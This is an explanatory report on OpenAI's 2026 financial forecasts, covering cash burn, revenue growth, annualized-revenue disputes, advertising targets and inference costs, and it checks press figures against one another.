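# OpenAI's forecast of no profit before 2030

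## What was reported in April 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected no profit before 2030. The forecast became widely known on April 6, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published figures from confidential documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI planned to spend $121 billion in 2028 on computing power for research, meaning the training runs and experiments behind new AI models. It expected to spend $85 billion more cash that year than it brought in. Counting research costs, it did not expect to break even until "the 2030s". In the forecast behind the April article, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash during 2026. By December 2026 it expected to burn $45 billion that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

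### The company

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to consumers and businesses, charges software developers for access to its models, and makes Codex, a tool that writes software. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex. ChatGPT had about 910 million weekly users in total, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and roughly 95% of them paid nothing. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, more than three times the 2024 figure.

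OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so it does not have to publish accounts. Outsiders know its finances mostly from its announcements and from documents that reach reporters. It relies on investors' money. The February announcement covered $110 billion of new investment ($50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank) at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By early April the round had grown to $122 billion, bringing the valuation to $852 billion including the new money. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, expected a stock listing in late 2026 or early 2027.

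That listing has not happened. OpenAI filed confidentially with the US securities regulator in June and then postponed the listing, as Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙, 2026) reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The official reason was public concern about the risks of fast AI development, but some investors cited doubts about how the market would value a company that keeps losing money. In November OpenAI was still raising money privately, reportedly $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026).

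### Profit, cash and the other terms

Some retellings of the April figures confuse losses with cash. The following example of one year at an invented AI company shows the difference.

| Item | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue from customers | 100 |
| Computing power to answer customers' requests | −55 |
| Staff, marketing and everything else, in cash | −35 |
| Staff pay in the form of shares | −5 |
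| Result before research compute | +5 |
| Computing power for research | −70 |
| Operating result | −65 |

*Revenue* is what the company earns from customers over the year, here $100 million. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving those customers. For an AI company, that cost is mostly *inference*, which means running finished models to answer requests. Here $45 million is left, so the gross margin is 45%.

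*Operating profit or loss* is revenue minus all running costs, including research, before interest and tax. The invented company has an operating loss of $65 million. It can also show investors an *adjusted* operating loss of $60 million by leaving out the pay it gives in shares. If it leaves out research compute as well as interest and tax, it can show a profit of $5 million. OpenAI gives investors figures both with and without research costs.

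*Cash burn*, also called negative free cash flow, is the amount by which the cash leaving a company in a period exceeds the cash coming in from its business. It can be well below the operating loss. Suppose the invented company's cloud supplier lets it defer $20 million of the research bill until next year. Since the shares also cost it no cash, its burn is $40 million, although its operating loss is still $65 million. Cash burn can also exceed the operating loss when a company buys its own servers, because it pays for them at once while its accounts spread the cost over several years.

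*Annualized revenue* is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a year. OpenAI multiplies its revenue from a recent four-week period by 13, according to a report by The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI: Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics*. If the invented company earned $12 million in the last four weeks of December, its annualized revenue is $156 million, though it earned $100 million that year. Because OpenAI was growing so fast, the $25 billion in annualized revenue it reached in February 2026 was nearly twice what it had earned in all of 2025.

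*Break-even* is the point at which losses end. The term can refer to operating profit or to cash, and the April report involves both.

### What the Journal published

The Journal's article, *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*, compared OpenAI with Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models. OODA Loop, a trade-news site, repeated the article's opening under the same title. The $121 billion for research and the $85 billion of cash burn both come from the article. OpenAI expected to burn that much cash even after almost doubling its sales from the year before. The Journal said such losses would exceed those of virtually any other listed company in history.

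Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that OpenAI was on track for a small pretax operating profit in 2026 excluding research compute, but would not break even until the next decade once that compute was included. Inference costs were taking more than half of revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic planned to spend far less than OpenAI on training, roughly $30 billion in 2028 according to *OpenAI vs Anthropic* in the newsletter aiafterhours.

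The $85 billion is a forecast of cash burn, not of operating loss, though the Journal referred to "such losses" in its next sentence and aiafterhours described "projected losses peaking at $85 billion". The two measures can differ widely. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI expected an operating loss of about $74 billion for 2028. Its forecast cash burn for that year was only $47 billion. If the forecast operating loss still exceeded the cash burn in early 2026, it was more than $85 billion for the year in which the burn peaked.

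### Where the figures came from

OpenAI and Anthropic had shown the documents to investors before they closed their funding rounds in early 2026. The Journal was not the first to report on OpenAI's forecasts from this period. In February The Information, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, had described projections with revenue about 27% higher than before and $665 billion of spending on training and running AI. The Decoder listed the cash flows from that report year by year:

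- 2026: −$25 billion
- 2027: −$57 billion
- 2028: −$85 billion
- 2029: −$51 billion
- 2030: +$39 billion

The figure for 2028 is the same $85 billion that the Journal printed about six weeks later. The two reports almost certainly come from one forecast, or from two close versions of it, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The Journal seems mainly to have added the research figure for 2028 and the comparison with Anthropic.

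A leaked forecast is good evidence of what management planned, and told investors, at one date, but it is better evidence for some lines than for others. OpenAI sets its own budget for research compute, so the $121 billion is at least a real intention. Revenue in 2028 depends on decisions customers have not yet made and on what competitors charge by then.

The figures are also unaudited, and OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion from the investors who read them. It therefore had a reason to make growth look fast. It had less reason to exaggerate its cash burn, though it did have to show that it needed such a large funding round. Outsiders could check only the 2025 figures at the time, and these were mixed. Revenue beat OpenAI's forecast by $100 million, but gross margin was 33% against a target of 46%. The Decoder attributed the margin shortfall partly to extra computing capacity that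 OpenAI had to buy at short notice and at high prices.

### From "the 2030s" to "at least 2030"

The year 2030 had appeared in reports well before April. In November 2025 Smith described an earlier set of documents, which the Journal had also obtained, as forecasting "meaningful profits by 2030". In January Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI did not expect to turn a profit "until 2030". The Journal's later phrase, "the 2030s", covers any year from 2030 to 2039.

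Fast Company retold the Journal's report under the headline *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030 as AI costs surge*, and Yahoo Finance (2026) carried the article. This is a fair reading, because 2030 is the first year of the 2030s. Digital Today wrote that break-even would come "only after 2030", which excludes 2030 itself, although the Journal's wording allows it. By June, Fortune (2026) was giving the date as "2030 at the earliest".

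"By 2030" is a deadline, whereas "at least 2030" would be consistent with a first profit in 2034. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether OpenAI moved its target for operating profit between November and April or reporters became more careful. Between autumn 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI's projection for 2030 barely changed, from $38 billion of positive cash flow to $39 billion, but its projections for the years before 2030 got much worse. These numbers fit a plan with the same end point and a far more expensive route to it.

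The retellings also tend to merge two dates:

- **Cash.** In the February documents OpenAI expected to become cash-flow positive in 2030.
- **Operating profit.** With research included, the Journal's report places this somewhere in the 2030s.

OpenAI's forecast of positive cash flow in 2030 does not establish that it will make a profit that year. A company can bring in more cash than it spends and still report an operating loss if it pays suppliers later and pays staff partly in shares. The April report therefore supports only the claim that OpenAI expects no profit before 2030.

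Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a digest of the Fast Company article, put research compute at $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and "below $100 million in 2030". That would be a cut of more than 99.9% in a single year, when OpenAI expected to be at its largest. "Million" is almost certainly a mistake for "billion". The mistake could have come from the digest or from Fast Company.

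The February figures can be used to check the $100 million figure for 2030. The Decoder reported training costs of $32 billion for 2026, around $65 billion for 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Adding the Journal's $121 billion for 2028 brings the first three years to $218 billion, which leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030 together. If 2029 is slightly above $121 billion, 2030 would be roughly $100 billion. If 2030 were only $100 million, nearly all of the $222 billion would fall in 2029, far more than "slightly higher" than $121 billion. The check assumes that the total starts in 2026 and that "training" and "compute for research" are the same budget line, but no plausible adjustment to either assumption would reduce the 2030 figure from billions to millions.

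The digest's revenue figure is better supported. It gave roughly $275 billion for 2030, while Fortune (2026) had reported in February that OpenAI expected more than $280 billion. The categories The Decoder listed (consumers, businesses, developers, and hardware with other new products) add up to $282.5 billion. A difference of this size could come from rounding or from reading a value off a chart.

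The aiafterhours newsletter made a less visible error by mixing forecasts from different dates. It gave OpenAI's projected cash burn as $17 billion in 2026 and $115 billion in total through 2029, both from the autumn 2025 forecast, but its figure of $57 billion for 2027 came from the February forecast. These figures cannot all be right, since the February forecast has OpenAI burning $142 billion in 2027 and 2028 alone.

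### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson defended the plan by saying that the company puts growth ahead of immediate profit. On this view, the many people who use ChatGPT for free are a long-term investment that could later produce revenue through advertising or paid subscriptions. OpenAI also argued that it could cut its training spending. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had made a similar point in November 2025. Smith reported that she said the company could break even if it wanted to.

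The April figures partly support this reply. Planned research compute in 2028 was $36 billion larger than the planned cash burn. If OpenAI paid for all of that computing in the same year, the rest of the business would bring in more cash than it used, and the burn would come entirely from a budget that management controls. Management would therefore have some control over when OpenAI first makes a profit.

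How far OpenAI's lack of profit is a choice depends on what happens to sales when research shrinks. The aiafterhours newsletter objected that without the research lab OpenAI would be selling last year's model, which by then is a commodity. That objection seems to me only partly right for a short pause in research, but serious for one lasting several years. OpenAI's forecast includes both the research budget and revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, and customers would hardly pay that much for models that competitors had overtaken. OpenAI also cannot cut its computing bills as quickly as it can cancel an experiment, because it has signed long-term contracts for capacity with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

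## Revenue and the growth the forecast needs

OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025. Both figures come from documents obtained by the independent journalist Ed Zitron and reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, according to *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note for the data company PitchBook. The figures for the next two quarters come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which drew on press reports of OpenAI's results.

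| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on the period before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3.7 | – |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 253% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 18% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | almost 50% |

Growth in 2026 has been uneven. OpenAI took in $1.9 billion a month in the first quarter, showing little or no growth from nearly $2 billion a month at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later called the first half of the year quite difficult. Revenue jumped in the third quarter, which Bloomberg, as cited by Dina, attributed to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into AI agents.

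That jump surprised some outsiders. In June Rolfes wrote that OpenAI would need much faster growth in the second half to reach its target of roughly $30 billion for 2026, and saw no sign of it in the data. Revenue for the first three quarters was $22.4 billion. If the fourth runs at the $50 billion annualized rate OpenAI had in November, it will add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion. The calculations below start from a slightly more generous $36 billion.

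### Subscriptions, business sales and advertising

OpenAI sells subscriptions and access to its models, and it has sold advertising since February 2026. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work* defines a business customer as any organization that pays for the workplace version of ChatGPT or for direct use of OpenAI's models through the developer platform. "Business" revenue therefore includes most of what software developers pay, and OpenAI has not published separate figures for the two.

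At the start of 2026, consumers brought in about 60% of revenue and businesses 40%. OpenAI expected the shares to become equal at the end of the year, but they did so by the summer. Friar, the chief financial officer, told shareholders on August 14 that most revenue now came from business customers, according to a CNBC story cited by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026). Brockman repeated this in public on November 4, according to Lü Qian (吕倩, 2026) of the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some later coverage presents Brockman's statement as new, although Friar had told shareholders the same thing almost three months earlier.

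Reports of OpenAI's July revenue growth conflict. According to IT Home, consumer revenue rose 20% from June to July and business revenue rose 32%. Yang Chen (杨宸), writing for Wallstreetcn, also gave 32% for business revenue but gave 20% as the growth in total revenue. Both relied on CNBC, but they cannot both be right, because if business revenue grew 32% and total revenue grew 20%, consumer revenue must have grown much less than 20%.

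OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 70% in three months to about $50 billion at the end of September, so it was about $29 billion at the end of June. Business revenue doubled over the same period. If businesses accounted for 45% to 50% of the total in June, their annualized revenue in September was between $26 billion and $29 billion, or 53% to 59% of the total. Advertising revenue was then between $1 billion and $2 billion, which leaves roughly $20 billion for consumer subscriptions.

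Subscriber numbers have also grown, though less than the headlines suggest. In December OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, about twice the 50 million it reported in February. But Faisal (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the new one includes business plans. Adding February's 9 million business users, whom Search Engine Land listed separately, gives a starting point of about 59 million and growth of about 70% in nine months.

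In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected that 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users, or about 220 million people, would pay for ChatGPT by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Projects 220 Million Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025). ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, and about 8% of them already pay if business seats are counted. Since that share is almost at the 2030 level, most of the remaining growth in subscribers would have to come from doubling the audience. OpenAI also has to replace the subscribers who leave, which Rolfes put at 41% a year.

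At $20 a month, the price of the Plus plan, 220 million subscribers would bring in about $53 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's total 2026 revenue, but only 19% of the $275 billion in the April report's forecast for 2030. Heavier use brings in more revenue from businesses that pay by use, but not from subscribers who stay on the same plan. This is one reason the forecast depends so heavily on businesses and advertisers.

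### How annualized revenue misleads

Most of the recent revenue figures for OpenAI are annualized, and accounts of how the company calculates them differ. According to The Information, it scales up four weeks of revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, wrote that it adds income from active subscriptions to a year's usage fees projected from recent usage. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026), who noted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day.

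In early December Friar said that annualized revenue from ChatGPT advertising had reached $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) linked the rise to Cyber Monday, November 30, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year in the United States. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) wrote that OpenAI had calculated the $3 billion figure by annualizing advertising revenue from that one day.

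Three billion dollars a year is $8.2 million a day, and $2 billion a year is $5.5 million a day. If Huxiu is right, the extra "$1 billion" is $2.7 million of additional advertising on a day when shops advertise more than usual, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI will earn from advertising in February.

The dispute of October 2026 involved much larger amounts. On September 29 Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, wrote that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, having grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. On October 8 the Financial Times put it at nearly $50 billion for the end of September. Journalists then gave several explanations of where the $70 billion had come from, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collected:

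- The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who had tried to make the company's revenue comparable with Anthropic's.
- A source familiar with the documents told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI.
- The Information traced it to an estimate by one unnamed investor, made after Friar said that annualized revenue had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September. It added that OpenAI had not disputed the earlier reports.
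- Reuters wrote that OpenAI itself had indicated $70 billion to investors at a separate event.

On October 9 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect annualized revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. This may explain the Reuters account. If OpenAI mentioned $70 billion at an investor event as a forecast for December, a listener could have mistaken it for the current figure. In November OpenAI told investors that the figure for September was roughly $50 billion.

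Part of the gap comes from accounting. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives an example from the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Mills's sources, the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

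No source has broken down the $20 billion difference, which is a lot for partners' cuts alone to explain. The investor may also have applied the 70% growth to the wrong starting figure. In August, Bloomberg and The Information had reported annualized revenue above $40 billion, and 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. But the 70% started from the end of June, and the August figure included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to its cloud customers, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. This is only a guess, though it would explain both the size of the number and the confusion about its source.

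OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion supports the lower figure. If annualized revenue rose from $29 billion to $50 billion during the quarter, it averaged about $40 billion, which is $10 billion for the quarter. If it had risen 70% to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been nearly $14 billion.

### The stall in autumn 2026

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, Forlini wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal. That shortfall implies a target of about $62.5 billion. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have brought revenue to almost exactly that amount by the end of November, so the internal target and the forecast that OpenAI gave investors in October seem to belong to the same plan. To meet the forecast, OpenAI would have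 to raise its annualized revenue by 40% in December alone.

The Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2, the model family that OpenAI released on November 17. Several early testers publicly criticized it, and one of them, the developer Theo Browne, did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on launch day that the company had much to do to make its models easier to work with, according to Huxiu. Consumer and business spending both grew less than OpenAI had expected, Park Jeong-min (박정민, 2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24.

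The reception of GPT-6.2 cannot be the whole explanation, because revenue had already been flat for about six weeks when the model came out. Competition fits the timing better. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which matched Anthropic's best model on a general test of ability at 40% of the cost per task. That price advantage lasted nineteen days, until Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which came close to Anthropic's best model on most tasks and also cost 40% as much. Google followed on October 13 with Gemini 4 Argon, which cost developers one fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

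Huxiu also cited estimates of spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% of the spending there in the week to December 3, while GPT-6 Astra had reached 23.9% at the same point after its release. Opus 5.5 once had 33.4%. OpenRouter does not cover ChatGPT subscriptions or the contracts that large companies sign directly with OpenAI, so these shares are a poor guide to OpenAI's total revenue. They do show that developers change models quickly, which is a bigger problem for a forecast that reaches to 2030 than one disappointing release.

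OpenAI answered that it was still in the early stages of realizing the technology's economic potential. It pointed to fast growth in advertising, new opportunities in cybersecurity and business revenue that had doubled in the third quarter. But the doubling came before the stall, and advertising is still too small to make up for it, since even the Cyber Monday figure is only 6% of the total. To widen its sales, OpenAI began selling the business version of ChatGPT through Amazon's cloud marketplace in November and expanded a deal with the software company Salesforce in early December.

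Growth could resume after the two flat months. Revenue also hardly grew at the start of 2026, and two quarters later it jumped by almost half. A popular new model could bring another such jump. But this pattern makes revenue hard to forecast even a quarter ahead, as OpenAI showed when it missed its October forecast within two months of making it.

### How fast revenue has to grow

The April report put revenue in 2030 at about $275 billion. OpenAI's presentation to investors in July raised this to $350 billion. From $36 billion in 2026, the higher target means multiplying revenue by 9.7 in four years. The yearly growth rate *g* follows from

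36 × (1 + *g*)⁴ = 350,

which gives *g* ≈ 0.77, or 77% a year. For $275 billion it is 66%. Both are far below OpenAI's growth in 2025 (253%) and 2026 (about 175%), but percentages of that kind are easier to achieve from a small base. The following table compares the targets with the growth of other large technology companies from a similar size, using revenue from their annual reports.

| Company and years | Revenue at start ($ billion) | Revenue at end ($ billion) | Growth per year |
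| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google/Alphabet, 2011–2015 | 38 | 75 | 19% |
| Amazon, 2010–2014 | 34 | 89 | 27% |
| Facebook/Meta, 2017–2021 | 41 | 118 | 30% |
| Apple, fiscal 2009–2013 | 43 | 171 | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030, April report | 36 | 275 | 66% |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030, July presentation | 36 | 350 | 77% |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2023–2026 | 27 | 216 | 100% |

If OpenAI's revenue grew as fast as Apple's did in the first years of the iPhone, it would reach about $143 billion in 2030, or 41% of the July target. At Meta's pace it would reach about $104 billion, which is within the $90 billion to $120 billion range that Rolfes thought OpenAI's first-quarter results could support, though that range looks somewhat low after the third quarter.

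Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI computing, grew even faster than OpenAI plans to, so growth at this pace is possible. But Nvidia sold mainly to a few very rich companies that were building data centers in the hope of future income from AI. OpenAI is supposed to earn that income, and has to get it from ordinary businesses, consumers and advertisers. Anthropic is a closer precedent. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, and even its second-quarter revenue was higher than OpenAI's in the third. This suggests that demand for AI can grow fast enough, at least for a few quarters, but also that OpenAI has to share it with a larger rival.

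The plan also needs much of the growth early. OpenAI's latest forecast for 2027 is $105 billion, three times this year's revenue, according to Huxiu. Reaching $350 billion from there would take growth of about 49% a year, not far above Apple's rate. Next year is therefore the hardest step, and the stall has made it harder. If annualized revenue had reached $70 billion in December, growth of about 6% a month would have produced $105 billion over 2027. Starting from $50 billion, it takes about 11% a month, and OpenAI would end the year at roughly $175 billion annualized. OpenAI grew faster than that in the third quarter, at about 19% a month, but has not shown it can do so for a whole year.

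### Advertising: from about $1 billion to $100 billion

OpenAI projected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Rolfes. The 2030 figure would be more than a third of the April report's total, or 29% of July's. Businesses and subscribers would have to pay OpenAI the other $250 billion a year in the July target, unless hardware or some other new product brought in part of it.

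ChatGPT began showing ads on February 9, 2026. Annualized ad revenue reached $100 million in about six weeks, and in May OpenAI let all US advertisers buy space through a self-service system. At the end of August, 200 days after the first ads, OpenAI announced that annualized ad revenue had reached $1 billion. By comparison, Google's yearly revenue first passed $1 billion in 2003, three years after it introduced AdWords, its system for selling search ads.

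Advertising revenue for 2026 will be much smaller than these annualized figures. If sales rose evenly between the announced levels and then stayed at the Cyber Monday rate until New Year, which is unlikely, revenue for the year would total about $950 million. That is well under half of the $2.5 billion OpenAI projected.

OpenAI's advertising revenue has to grow a hundredfold in four years, from about $1 billion to about $100 billion, more than tripling every year. Google's total revenue grew about elevenfold in the four years after 2003. Rolfes calculated that Google took around 17 years to reach $100 billion of advertising revenue and Meta around 15, and called OpenAI's four-year path unprecedented. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had not reached $100 billion after more than six years. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026), who wrote a book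 on Google's rise, also concluded that OpenAI's story is different from Google's, though he thought the company was hoping to repeat Google's success.

Comparing the number of years is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Google and Meta had to persuade companies to advertise online at all, while OpenAI can compete for budgets that already exist. Comparing revenue per user avoids this problem. With the 2.6 billion weekly users that OpenAI projected for 2030, $100 billion comes to about $38 per user a year. Google earned about $23 per monthly user when it reached $100 billion, and Meta about $30, based on Rolfes's user numbers. Meta's advertising revenue had grown to about $161 billion by 2024, according to its accounts, or $48 for each person who used its apps daily.

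On this measure the target looks extremely ambitious but not absurd. OpenAI would need to more than double its audience and, within five years of its first advertisement, earn nearly as much from each user as Meta does after almost two decades. If its audience stayed at today's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would need $83 from each.

It is also unclear how well the advertisements work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that days before OpenAI announced its first $1 billion, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT advertisements. Companies often test a new place to advertise with small budgets, so revenue can grow quickly at first. To reach tens of billions, OpenAI needs these companies to come back with their regular budgets, which they will do only if the advertisements sell enough to pay for themselves.

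## The cost of answering users

OpenAI has to pay for computing power every time someone uses ChatGPT. This computing, called inference, cost about two thirds of the company's revenue in 2025, by the measure it gives investors. The forecast assumes that this share will fall to between a third and a half.

### From a request to a bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and developers pay by the token. OpenAI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). A question with a few pages attached might come to 3,000 tokens and the answer to 500, which would cost the developer 1.1 cents. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output, the price rises to 6.1 cents. An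 agent fixing a program might call the model 100 times, reading 30,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time. That would cost $7 before any discount for text the model has already processed.

OpenAI's own cost depends mainly on chip time. Suppose a cloud provider rents out a chip for $3 an hour, and the chip generates 1,000 tokens a second across all the users it is serving. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a cost of $0.83 per million. If the chip is idle half the time because demand drops at night, each token costs twice as much. Electricity matters less. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 15 cents of power an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the rent already covers this.

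OpenAI rents most of its computing from Microsoft. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, though some of that may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than rent for computing.

Serving one more user costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, and successful software companies typically have gross margins above 70%. At OpenAI, more users bring in more revenue but also require more infrastructure, according to the trade-news site VKTR. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue and cash burn both tripled from a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* presents this as a sign that growth had not yet made the business more efficient. But cash burn includes research spending, so gross margin is a better test.

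### What the gross margin figures count

Reports give three different margins for OpenAI, and two of them moved in opposite directions in 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted gross margin, as given to investors | 40% | 33% | – |
| Gross margin calculated from the accounts | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| "Compute margin" on paying users | – | 70% (October) | – |

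*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, treats the adjusted margin as revenue minus the cost of inference for both free and paying users. A margin of 33% then implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Sacra, which researches private companies, put the figure at $8.4 billion.

OpenAI's audited cost of revenue was lower, at $2.65 billion in 2024 and $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* used these figures to calculate the margins of 28% and 43%, and concluded that ChatGPT earns OpenAI far more than it costs to run, even with hundreds of millions of free users.

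That conclusion holds only if the $7.5 billion includes inference for free users. It probably leaves out most of that cost, since it is below both estimates of total inference costs. According to an earlier leak, covered in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, inference cost $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025 alone.

Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI books the computing for free users under sales and marketing. They cited a report that inference for paying users cost about $4.5 billion in 2025. Microsoft's 20% share of revenue would add $2.6 billion, for a total of $7.1 billion, close to the audited $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion, enough to include roughly $4 billion for free users. However, only $527 million of that went to Microsoft, so other cloud providers would have had to run most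 of the free service. Because these figures roughly match, I think the 43% margin mostly describes paying customers, but we would need fuller accounts to confirm it.

OpenAI's compute margin, which by definition covers paying users, had reached 70% in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years*. This is consistent with the $4.5 billion figure, which gives a 66% margin for the whole year. If both free users and Microsoft's share count as costs, the 2025 margin drops to about 13%.

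Press reports disagree on whether the 39% margin for early 2026 was a rise or a fall. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reported a rise from 33%, while Huxiu reported a fall from 42%. Huxiu used a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion and compared it with the same line in the 2025 accounts, so its two margins were probably calculated the same way. The Decoder's 33% may be the margin for the first quarter of 2025, since the article's other comparisons are with a year earlier. If so, both reports are right, and the margin rose during 2025 before falling back. For the third quarter, Dina reported an adjusted operating margin of −109%, up from −150% in the second, but research costs dominate that figure, so it is a poor measure of inference costs.

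### Why the margin missed its target

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, while revenue grew about three and a half times. That would have cut its margin from 40% to 32%. A 40% margin on 2024 revenue means costs of $2.2 billion, which would have risen to $8.9 billion in 2025. To reach its target of 46%, OpenAI would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less.

Part of the overrun came from expensive capacity that OpenAI bought at short notice when demand exceeded expectations. Rolfes blamed a longer-lasting problem, OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. If Rolfes is right, the margin cannot improve much before 2027, when OpenAI's own chip, designed with Broadcom, could start to lower costs.

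The difference matters for the forecast because a shortage ends when planned capacity arrives, while replacing chips takes years. Rolfes probably underestimated how much software could cut costs in the meantime. Around the middle of 2026, OpenAI's engineers halved the cost of inference, according to a report by The Information that Long Yue (龙玥) summarized for Wallstreetcn. OpenAI kept the method secret even from most of its own staff because it feared that other labs would copy it.

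In February OpenAI expected future margins of 52% to 67%, below its earlier goal of 70% by 2029. The range probably reflects how margins would change over several years, rather than uncertainty about 2029. Sacra put projected inference costs for 2026 at $14.1 billion, which would leave a margin of 53% on the $30 billion of revenue then forecast. OpenAI therefore seems to have planned to reach the bottom of the range this year. The first-quarter margin of 39% was well below that, even though it probably leaves out most of the cost of free users.

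### Free users

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. That is about $4 billion, or less than $5 for each of roughly 865 million people. Rolfes put the cost lower, at $2.9 billion. Including the cost of free users lowers OpenAI's margin from 66% to 33%.

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI defends the expense as a long-term investment that "drives broad adoption". Sevilla and colleagues likewise called free inference OpenAI's main way of advertising its products.

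A rough calculation gives this defense some support. If free users account for 40% to 50% of the $14.1 billion projected for 2026, they cost $5.6 billion to $7.1 billion a year. OpenAI gained about 41 million paying subscribers in nine months, so the free tier's cost over that period comes to $100 to $130 per added subscriber. A subscriber paying $20 a month at a 66% margin covers that in eight to ten months, and one on the $8 plan in about two years. The calculation overstates the free tier's contribution by crediting it with the entire gain, but understates it by leaving out new subscribers who replaced people who had left.

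Serving about 1.1 billion free users costs OpenAI between $5 and $6.50 per person a year. Before the holidays, annualized advertising revenue was $2 billion, about a third of the total cost. Advertising could cover the rest sooner than OpenAI's large advertising target suggests, because OpenAI would need to earn only a small fraction of what Meta earns per user.

### When cheaper tokens do not raise the margin

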